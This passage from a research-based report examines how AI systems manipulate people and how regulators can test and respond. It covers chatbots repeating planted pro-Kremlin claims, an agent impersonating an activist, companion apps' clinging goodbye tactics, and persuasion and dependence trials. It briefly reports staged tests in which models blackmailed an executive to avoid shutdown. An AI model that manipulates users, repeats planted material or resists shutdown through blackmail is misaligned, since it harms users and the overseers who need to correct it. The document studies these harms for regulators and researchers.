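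When Zhang and colleagues let the model see users' goals during training, it largely went back to targeting, as in the earlier experiments. If a system has a memory or profile that reveals who is susceptible, testers therefore have to pose as susceptible people, because an average user may see nothing wrong. If it has no such information, the harm is more likely to be slight and spread across all users, and testers are more likely to find it by comparing the model with its previous version.

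### Third-party steering

An outsider can also reach a chatbot's users without access to the chatbot, by publishing false claims that it repeats. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network. The network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume and have few human readers. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Users then get the claims from an assistant that has usually been reliable about other things, rather than directly from the propagandist.

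How well planting works is disputed. Later in 2025, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found that about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. They thought that chatbots used the network's sites mostly when better sources had little information on a subject. If they are right, part of the remedy is to fill those gaps, which pursuing the network's owners would not do. The French agency's fake newsrooms show that anyone with a budget can use the method. Anthropic found that the agency designed its articles to climb search rankings, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer.

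Advertisers who pay the provider for a place in a chatbot's answers also belong to this type, but in their case the provider has agreed to the steering.

### Personal misuse

Sometimes the user is the manipulator and the victim is someone the user knows, or pretends to know. Anthropic found that people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, had used an agent built on Claude to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, told it that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise. The scheme was part of a larger influence operation, so it belongs to two types. A public warning about propaganda would not have helped the contacts much, because they thought they were talking to a man they trusted. Private fraud works the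 same way, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams.

Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested how readily an AI agent would help people manipulate others. They wrote 110 requests, half as would-be manipulators and half as people worried that someone was manipulating them. In one request, a manipulator wanted to keep a person "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. An agent running a small local model gave harmful help with 69 per cent of the manipulators' requests, and a general instruction to be safe reduced this only to 60 per cent. These figures are uncertain, because a second AI judge put the 69 per cent figure at 36 per cent, and three human annotators often disagreed about what counted as harmful help. A commercial assistant with heavy safety training might refuse more often.

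Tan and colleagues had more success with a filter written for this kind of harm, and the judges found no harmful help in what it let through. But when the filter had no information about whether a user was the manipulator or the victim, it blocked an answer to someone who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim to be the only one who understood them. Victims and manipulators ask about the same things, so a provider that refuses the whole subject will also refuse to help victims.

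### A model with ends of its own

In all five types, either a person supplies the purpose or the behaviour results from a training signal that people chose. A system might also manipulate people for its own ends, but the evidence for this comes mainly from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company, and many of them blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down. However, blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation.

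On public policy topics, Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues, most often appeals to fear, in 30.3 per cent of replies when they had explicitly steered the model to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when they had not. The second figure shows that a model may manipulate without being told to, though the researchers had still given it the goal. Williams and colleagues read the private reasoning of their trained models and found that it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely stated a harmful motive. They warned that this reasoning may not reflect what drives the model. An investigator should therefore rule out a hidden instruction and a bad training signal before concluding that a system had its own agenda. Even if it did have one, the provider would still be the one able to change the system.

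### What each framing misses

Security analysts look for an adversary, which suits outside operations and planted material. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Meta's engagement targets do not fit that definition because Meta published them under its own name, and neither does the GPT-4o update, which had no hidden actor. Anthropic's misuse report covers seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to the copying of its models, and the wrongdoer in all of them is an outsider. A provider's threat team can do its job very well without ever investigating the provider's own product.

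Consumer law has the opposite limitation, because it covers only commercial conduct. The FTC's authority extends to conduct in or affecting commerce, and the European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices applies to people acting in the course of a trade or profession. Neither description fits a foreign ministry's propaganda, and a single scheme can be both commercial and political. Anthropic found one operator in Kenya who had Claude write batches of 50 tweets in the voice of ordinary citizens, praising a minister and attacking the opposition, and who used the same template to promote retail brands. A consumer agency would recognise the brand promotion as fake customer endorsements, but would probably have no power over the political tweets.

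Product liability law does not require an adversary or a bad motive, so it is well suited to training side effects. It does little for someone who read a fake news site but never used the product used to write it. A duty of loyalty fits commercial design and paid steering, but it does not protect the activist's contacts, who trusted the activist rather than a company.

### Signs of a wrong classification

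The clearest sign that investigators have blamed the wrong party is that the behaviour continues after that party is gone. If a provider closes a network of accounts and its chatbot keeps flattering new users, the accounts weren't the cause. Investigators can test for the cause before they act by repeating the conversation and changing one thing at a time. If the sales pressure stops when they remove the deployer's instructions, they should look at the deployer. If a false claim disappears when they switch off web search, someone may have planted it online. If an older version of the model behaves well on the same prompts, the cause is probably in the newer version's training.

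Another warning sign is a case based only on what people said, with no evidence of who they were. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that joined an argument Americans were already having. An official who looked only at opinions would mistake real critics of AI for foreign agents. Officials could also misjudge the local researchers who worked for Dark Clark. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that they acted in good faith. An official could also blame a government without evidence. The French agency's articles on Congo generally took the Congolese government's side, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed them.

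When an agency mistakenly treats a case as a consumer protection problem, the case tends to stall early because the agency cannot name a business that stood to profit from the victim's decision. A case mistakenly treated as a security problem can last much longer, because a skilful adversary would also be hard to find. The team can limit this by setting a date by which it must either produce evidence of an outsider or test the system itself. Such tests usually require the hidden instructions from the deployer and older versions of the model from the provider.

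## Testing whether a system manipulates people

After investigators identify who controls a system, they still have to show that it manipulates people. Suppose a regulator has obtained the hidden instructions of the bank's assistant and suspects that its remarks about bereavement help to sell annuities. To test this, the regulator has to choose an outcome to measure, a fair comparison, a follow-up period and a group of customers who may be especially vulnerable, and each choice limits what the regulator can prove.

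### Designing the test

The outcome comes first, because it determines what a positive result would mean.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What a difference between randomly assigned groups would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Ratings of agreement before and after | The conversation changed minds | Whether it gave reasons or bypassed them |
| Purchase | Choices with something at stake | The system steered spending | Whether the product suited the buyer |
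| Time spent | Time spent after the user tries to leave | The system delayed people who wanted to go | Whether the delay hurt them |
| Dependence | Distress, reliance and use over weeks or months | The system created or deepened a need | Whether the need crowds out anything better |
| Quality of reasoning | Ability to explain drawbacks, alternatives and the seller's motive | The system impaired judgement | Whether the impairment lasts |

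Reasoning is the outcome closest to manipulation itself, but researchers have mostly measured the other four.

A fair comparison changes only the suspected tactic. The regulator could randomly assign some customers to the assistant as it is, and others to a version that gives the same facts about annuities but never mentions their private lives. If more customers in the first group buy, the personal remarks made the difference. Comparing the assistant with a leaflet would mix the effect of the remarks with that of being able to ask questions, and comparing it with nothing would also add the effect of the facts. The trial would measure persuasion, and manipulation might account for much of that or none.

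Even persuasion is hard to establish without random assignment. In *Shaping Opinion*, Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) showed 120 adolescents and 25 adults a live debate between AI characters about regulating technology, and found more support for regulation afterwards. They did not randomly assign anyone to a comparison group, and a debate between human speakers on the same subject might have had the same effect.

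The trial also has to be large enough. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

people, where *p* is the average share of customers who buy and *δ* is the difference between the groups that the regulator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting. If about half of customers buy, it takes 400 people per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and 40,000 to detect a difference of one point.

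A random sample may include very few of the people most at risk. If only 2 per cent are susceptible, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a random group of 400 customers would include about eight. The regulator should therefore deliberately recruit recently bereaved customers and commit in advance to reporting their results separately, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find an effect in one of them by chance. The follow-up should also allow time for customers to change their minds. For an annuity, it should take place no earlier than the end of the customer's right to cancel.

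Even an excellent trial measures only an average effect across customers. A court would need further evidence to decide whether the assistant caused a particular customer's loss.

### Auditing a system's replies

An audit records how often a system uses a tactic. It is cheaper than a trial because it needs no human subjects, but for the same reason it measures no effect on anyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that works on digital rights, has published a useful list of what to look for. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, describe 37 dark patterns in five groups:

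- exploiting data and memory, for example by sharing data by default or making an account hard to delete
- misleading users, for example by claiming to be a therapist
- putting engagement ahead of the user's autonomy, for example by prolonging conversations
- creating a false social or emotional connection, for example by simulating vulnerability
- pushing people to spend, for example through pressured selling or unclear advertising.

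Joshi and colleagues drew on hundreds of existing lists of dark patterns in other technologies and kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots. They discuss "hypothetical impacts" on users and warn that their examples may not recur, because a chatbot's replies vary. A regulator can turn the list into a checklist by writing a test conversation for each pattern and running it enough times to calculate how often the pattern appears. For some patterns, such as default data sharing, the regulator only needs to check the settings. The results would show that a system behaves in a certain way, but not that the behaviour influenced or harmed anyone.

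The most thorough audit so far covers only how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app and found six manipulative tactics, five of which they later tested on people.

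| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
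| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59 per cent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57, Replika to 31, Character.ai to 26.5 and Chai to 13.5. The study's headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average of these five apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish run by a public benefit corporation, never responded manipulatively, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31 per cent.

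These rates don't show whether a clingy goodbye comes from the provider's training or from whoever wrote the character. On some of the apps, the auditors talked to popular characters picked at random, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters that its users created. An auditor could separate the two causes by writing a plain character and giving it the same test.

Transcripts of real customer conversations have a similar limit. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) notes that counting pieces of advice or statements of decision in shopping logs does not measure the same thing as comparing randomly assigned groups. A customer who tells a chatbot "I'll take it" may have planned to buy the item all along, so the statement alone doesn't show that the chatbot influenced the purchase.

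### Keeping people after they say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. After the friendly farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. All five tactics had a clear effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes as after 15.

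The comparison is fair in the sense the regulator needs, because the groups differed only in the message being tested. The result is also better evidence of manipulation than most, because the participants had already said they were leaving and the messages gave them no good reason to change their minds. Curiosity partly explained why people stayed for "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants said again that they were leaving.

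The main weakness is that the researchers decided when people should say goodbye. Someone told to leave may be easier to keep talking than someone who has to collect a child from school. The participants were also paid, although they did not know they would earn extra for staying.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the fictional company behind it. Their intention to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale, was 46 after the neutral goodbye, 74 after restraint and 70 after emotional neglect. It was 43 after the "one more thing" message, no worse than after the neutral goodbye, though that message had kept people longest. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find the most effective tactics, and a company that worries only about its reputation has little reason to stop using this tactic.

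Half a minute of extra conversation sounds trivial, but it adds up. Imagine an app with a million users who each have one conversation a day. De Freitas and colleagues looked at records from three chatbots and found that people said goodbye in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations. Take the lowest figure, and suppose that the app responds manipulatively to 37.4 per cent of goodbyes. Suppose also that each such reply holds the user for 27 extra seconds, as the commonest tactic did. The total for one day is then

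1,000,000 × 0.115 × 0.374 × 27 ≈ 1.16 million seconds.

The average user loses 1.2 seconds a day and would never notice. Together, the users lose about 323 hours a day, or 118,000 hours a year. This is a rough estimate because the inputs come from different apps and a paid experiment, and lost time is not always harmful. The total would be the same if 990,000 users lost nothing and the other 10,000 stayed almost two minutes longer every day. If those 10,000 were the loneliest people on the app, a regulator would want to know, but could not tell from the average.

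### Steering what people buy

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the best trial of commercial steering, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books suited readers no better than the others on average, so if readers chose them well over 20 per cent of the time, the excess would have to come from the promotion. This avoids the difficulty in the annuity case, where the product might have been right for the customer anyway.

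In a study by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The figure was similar, at 26.8 per cent, when they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. It rose to 61.2 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The instruction to persuade therefore accounted for most of the increase. The study used five leading models and found no significant differences between them.

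The chatbots seldom lied, and invented claims were only three percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was most closely linked to making the alternatives less appealing, by attaching warnings to them or describing them flatly. An agency that checked these conversations for false statements would have cleared most of them.

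Only 22 per cent of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers also told it to hide its intentions, its success rate fell to 40.7 per cent, but fewer people (15 per cent) reported bias.

Another group saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and 55.5 per cent of them still chose a sponsored one. The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that labels are useless. With about 400 people per group, it could detect a difference of around 10 points, and its data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. It is safer to conclude that labels leave most of the effect in place.

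Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices, by offering them a dollar instead of the book. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, and learning about the sponsorship reduced the share who kept them by only about five percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But 61 to 70 per cent of people in each group preferred the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. Most people evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, so the trial is weak evidence of how people would feel about an annuity.

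Whether the steering counts as manipulation depends on the group. The unlabelled chatbot appeared to be a neutral adviser and hid the reason for its recommendations, which fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence. With labels and a warning, the steering was closer to ordinary pushy selling.

### Changing what people believe

The largest study of political chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measures only persuasion (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

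GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, were less effective than the general instruction to be persuasive.

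Rational persuasion consists of giving people facts, but the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that was accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

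The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. Making 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes may still bypass people's judgement, because nobody can check that many in that time. To find out, researchers would have to test how well people could weigh the claims, but this study recorded only their final opinions.

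Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to separating the two. Their control group read cards that argued for one side, so everyone received slanted information, but only some received it in conversation. Some of the people who talked to the model got a version with a covert goal, and others got a version that the researchers had also told to use manipulative techniques. The researchers measured actions as well as opinions. People could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus in the policy studies, stake a bonus on an investment in the finance studies, and give up a bonus for a trial of a food supplement in the health studies. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

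The model was most effective in finance, where both versions beat the cards on three of four outcomes. It was least effective in health, where the version with only a covert goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every comparison. A provider that has tested its chatbot on American voters therefore knows little about how it will affect Indian patients.

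In the policy studies, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate people, but the instruction made no detectable difference to what people believed or did. In finance it made a detectable difference to one of the four outcomes, and in health it changed more people's minds. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people less, while those that disparaged other groups tended to change them more. These last two results are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they examined.

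Audits and trials cannot replace each other. A system that uses more manipulative language may be no more effective, and a trial can miss a model's failed attempts to frighten people. Whether those attempts matter depends on whether the law punishes the attempt or only the harm. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because some of the people who changed their minds may have responded to good arguments.

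### Becoming dependent

Dependence takes longer to appear, and the comparison is harder to get right. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

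In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. People were also six points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They felt less understood over time. They liked the system less but found it harder to leave, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

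Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, so an investigator who looks only for extreme behaviour may miss the kind that creates the most attachment. The appeal also faded over time, so short trials overstate it. Meta's week-long trials of its AI characters would have measured the early enthusiasm and little of what followed.

The trial does not isolate manipulation, though, because Kirk and colleagues varied several traits together. The relationship-seeking versions were warmer and funnier, but they also simulated emotion and claimed experiences that no model can have. Anyone who wanted to ban the false claims but allow the humor would need a trial that varied them separately.

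*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial was small, and a habit is milder than dependence, but the result is a reason not to treat repeated use as proof of harm.

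Researchers have had to rely on surveys to study longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey answered the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can establish whether the app reduced people's human contact or people turned to the app because their social lives were already shrinking. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the heaviest users in a four-week study by Fang and colleagues ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but the same doubt applies because the study did not assign them to heavy use.

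### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Most of these trials involved some deception, because people who know that a chatbot is steering them may behave differently. But the participants had volunteered. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and Akbulut and colleagues explained everything afterwards and quizzed participants to check that they understood.

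The University of Zurich researchers who ran AI accounts on Reddit tested forum members without asking their permission. Members could not refuse or withdraw because they did not know an experiment was under way. One account falsely claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape. Yin and Heng report that when the experiment became public, users were furious and some sent the researchers threatening letters. They said the accounts had damaged trust between members.

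The experiment was realistic because it involved real people arguing about things they cared about, but it could not separate persuasion from manipulation. The accounts mixed arguments with false, tailored life stories, and the researchers compared them with whichever humans happened to be commenting. A trial that gave consenting volunteers the same argument with and without the false life story would separate the two better.

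A regulator who wants evidence from real use could ask providers for the results of the randomised trials they already run on customers when they release new versions. This requires no new deception. Research trials with consenting participants use small stakes, such as e-books and small bonuses, because no ethics board would let researchers talk bereaved people out of their savings. The results may therefore not carry over to larger decisions.

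### Four measures for comparing results

The Stanford task force proposes four measures for comparing attacks and defences across studies: conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. Yin and Heng do not define them, but each term has a natural reading.

- Conversion is how many more people change a belief or act because of the system. In the book trial, the instruction to persuade raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34 points over the neutral chatbot.
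- Persistence is how much of the effect remains later, as in the one-month follow-up on political opinions.
- Dependence is how far people come to need the system. Sadness when conversations end is one sign of it.
- Provenance is whether anyone can trace the influence to its source. Readers who met the persuasive chatbot scored 18 per cent on Salvi and colleagues' measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books, and about 10 per cent when it hid its intentions.

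A regulator could ask every provider to report these four numbers, but the first three do not distinguish manipulation from good teaching. An excellent doctor also changes patients' minds, the change lasts, and patients may be sorry when the doctor retires. Provenance is better for telling the two apart, but it misses open pressure, as does the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

The annuity trial does not measure how well customers reason, but the regulator could add this at little cost. After the conversation, customers in both groups would explain the product's main drawback, name an alternative and say why they thought the assistant had recommended it. A week later, they would see the same facts without the assistant and choose again. If customers who heard the remarks about their bereavement bought more often, understood less of what they had bought and changed their minds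 more often a week later, the regulator would have evidence of manipulation, even if everything the assistant told them was true.

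## Responding to manipulation as a security threat

When the evidence points to an outsider who used false accounts or planted material for a chatbot to repeat, governments and companies can follow a procedure borrowed from computer security. The most complete public version is the "deterrence playbook" from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026). The EEAS divides an operation into phases, from raising money to publishing, and looks for a point in each phase where someone could interrupt it. It describes the behaviour it counters as "mostly non-illegal", which is why courts play a small part in most of the steps.

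| Step | Who acts | What evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Providers' threat teams, platforms, government monitors, researchers | Signs of coordination or disguise |
| Describe | Analysts | A link, screenshot or data point for each technique |
| Attribute | Governments, sometimes companies | No fixed standard; a stated degree of confidence |
| Disrupt accounts | Providers and platforms | A breach of the terms of service |
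| Warn the public | Governments, companies, journalists | Enough to avoid accusing the wrong party |
| Sanction | In the EU, member governments acting unanimously | A named person or body whose conduct fits an existing sanctions regime |
| Exclude a product | Legislatures, or agencies for their own devices | Foreign control and a plausible risk |
| Build resilience | Schools, health services, local government, media | None about any particular operator |

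A more severe response does not require more evidence. A legislature can force a company out of the country without proof that it has manipulated anyone, even though a provider needs proof of a broken rule before it closes one account.

### Detecting and describing an operation

The Pravda network, whose false claims some chatbots repeat, has been through most of these steps. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, exposed it under the name Portal Kombat. It had found at least 193 websites with similar designs and shared hosting that republished Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in bulk. The agency could identify the network from this pattern without judging whether any single article was false.

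Monitors' findings depend on where they can look. The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and found 88 per cent of the material on X, partly because X's data is easier to get than that of other large platforms. Chatbot conversations are even harder to observe. Outside monitors can find the websites that feed a chatbot and can ask it test questions, but only the provider can see its conversations with users.

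Analysts then describe their findings in terms that let others compare them. Most use DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management), which volunteers modelled on a catalogue of hackers' methods. According to CogSecCollab's *About the DISARM frameworks*, the volunteers began the half that describes attackers in December 2018 and the half that describes countermeasures in November 2019. CogSecCollab, the non-profit that grew out of this work, is named after cognitive security.

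Debunk.org's *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* describes a framework that divides an operation into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. These contain 16 tactics, which are an operator's goals at each stage, and 391 techniques for reaching them. Each technique has a code. For example, T0085 means developing text, and T0085.001 means developing it with AI. An analyst first writes down the observations, then finds the closest code for each and keeps the evidence beside it so that a colleague can check it.

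Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research group, applied the codes to a set of pro-Kremlin accounts on X with names such as @SprinterFamily. The researchers found that the operator had been renaming two accounts, though they looked like a series of replacements for suspended ones. X gives every account a permanent number, and there were only two numbers behind the various names. Renaming accounts has its own code. In another case, someone posing as a journalist from the respected outlet Meduza lured candidates in Lithuania's 2024 presidential election into interviews. The interviews then appeared on a Belarusian YouTube channel, dubbed into Lithuanian. The two operations used different platforms, but the reports share the codes for distorting facts and for targeting audiences by region. An analyst with hundreds of coded cases can count such overlaps without reading every report.

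In 2023 the EU and the United States adopted DISARM as part of a common standard for exchanging this information. The codes cover behaviour, but not who was responsible, how many people saw the material or whether it changed anyone's mind. Debunk.org uses a second framework, ABCDE (actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect), for those questions. DISARM also depends on there being an operator with a plan. It suits the Pravda network, but an analyst would struggle to code the flattering GPT-4o update, which nobody designed to influence anyone. The countermeasures are weaker than the attacker codes. The DISARM Foundation calls them "less mature", and the project advises caution about some of the 140 entries, which include censorship because authoritarian governments use it.

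### Establishing who is responsible

Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation, and it usually takes two stages. Technical analysts first group incidents that appear to share an operator, without naming one. Governments then decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. VIGINUM traced the Pravda sites to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and left the diplomatic accusation to ministers.

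Investigators often never reach the second stage, attribution. The EEAS attributed 29 per cent of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China, and left 65 per cent unattributed. It says that the unattributed incidents show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Those signs are reasonable grounds for further investigation, but shared tools can mislead analysts. The same group of fake accounts on X amplified both Operation Overload, which favours Russia, and Spamouflage, which favours China, apparently because the group was for hire. An analyst who relied only on matching accounts might have mistaken the two operations for a single one.

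The EEAS also examined about 3,000 of the most active channels and classed 86 per cent as merely "state-aligned". Some of these are surely covert Russian outlets, but a citizen who sincerely agrees with Moscow would look much the same in a network diagram. Sanctions require an analyst to tell the two apart, whereas a platform can close a fake account for breaking its rules without making that distinction.

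### Disrupting, warning and sanctioning

Providers and platforms can act within hours because they enforce their own terms of service. TikTok removed more than 13,000 fake accounts active during Moldova's 2025 elections. Police can go further where they find a crime. In Operation SIMCARTEL, also in 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a service behind 49 million fake accounts. Removing accounts and arresting people does little against the Pravda network, which publishes on its own websites. But a provider can stop its chatbot from using those sites when it searches the web, which may protect users sooner than any government could.

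A public warning can bring an operation to the attention of people who would never otherwise have seen it. The EEAS found that most of the networks it tracked in 2025 failed to attract real engagement. The exception was Storm-1516, a Russian operation whose stories entered genuine public debate. It makes sense to warn the public about Storm-1516, but to brief only platforms and other specialists about many of the rest.

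EU sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid companies to provide money or services to those listed. Member governments impose them by unanimous political decision, without a trial. The EEAS counts more than 200 listings for information manipulation under three sanctions regimes, including one for TigerWeb. It stresses that sanctions target people and organisations and do not regulate speech. That distinction is not always clear, since in March 2022 the EU used sanctions to take the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik off the air.

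Doppelgänger, an operation that imitates established news outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, is the best test of whether sanctions work. The EU sanctioned the two Russian companies behind it in July 2023. According to the EEAS, its activity in 2025 was stable or slightly lower. It registered fewer lookalike web addresses and seems to have left Meta's platforms, but it also began to target Hebrew speakers. The operation survived in a somewhat reduced form, and it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to sanctions.

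Defenders tend to measure success by the damage to the operator. The EEAS wants to raise attackers' costs, and Miguel Serrano and Sessa, who compared responses for the Brussels group EU DisinfoLab, rated them by how much they helped remove a campaign from public view. These goals are sensible for an agency that cannot run trials on the public, but meeting them does not show whether fewer people were manipulated.

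### Forcing the sale of TikTok

The most severe remedy is to remove a product from foreign control. In April 2024 the United States passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, 270 days to sell the app's American operation. After that, app stores and hosting companies that still distributed or supported TikTok would risk penalties of up to $5,000 per user. A sale would count only if the president found that it ended Chinese control of the app and any cooperation over its recommendation algorithm. Congress did not have to show that ByteDance had broken a law.

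The government gave two reasons for the Act: China could collect sensitive data on some 170 million American users, and it could covertly change what TikTok showed them. The government conceded that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but a federal appeals court accepted both reasons in December 2024.

On 17 January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on the data argument alone. The justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason by itself, so they did not decide whether the fear of manipulation could also support it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad they had left the question open, because "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" A legislator who cites the case as authority for protecting citizens from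 manipulation by a foreign product is therefore claiming more than the Court decided.

President Trump postponed enforcement for a year. In January 2026 a joint venture took charge of American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm. Oracle and other investors own most of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The remedy changed who could steer what Americans see without removing the power to do so. This makes sense if the danger is a foreign government, but it would not help someone who complained that the feed exploited their weaknesses, since the new owners have the same commercial reasons to let it.

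The Act would also probably not cover a foreign chatbot that talks to each person privately. It covers ByteDance's apps by name, but the president can add another company's app only if people can use it to view content that other users have created.

### Banning foreign chatbots

Governments have imposed narrower bans on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. Within weeks, Australia, Taiwan and several American states, beginning with Texas, had barred the chatbot from government devices. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and South Korea's suspended new downloads for about two months.

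These decisions rested mainly on data, as the TikTok ruling did, although testers had quickly shown that the chatbot avoided discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. If an American company runs one on its own servers, user data need not reach China, but any slant from the model's training remains. Banning the app therefore addresses the data risk but not the slant in downloaded models. A ban on government devices is narrower still. It protects official secrets, but a civil servant can still ask the same chatbot for advice at home.

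A government worried about slant would have to test for it, and the tests would be the same for foreign and domestic models. It could ask both kinds of model the same contested questions and compare their answers, or run randomised trials of their effect on people's opinions.

### Developers as defenders

AI companies take part in this procedure as investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, ban the accounts behind influence operations. Companies also use safety frameworks to try to judge, before release, whether a model could be used as a weapon to persuade people. These frameworks are policies that state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

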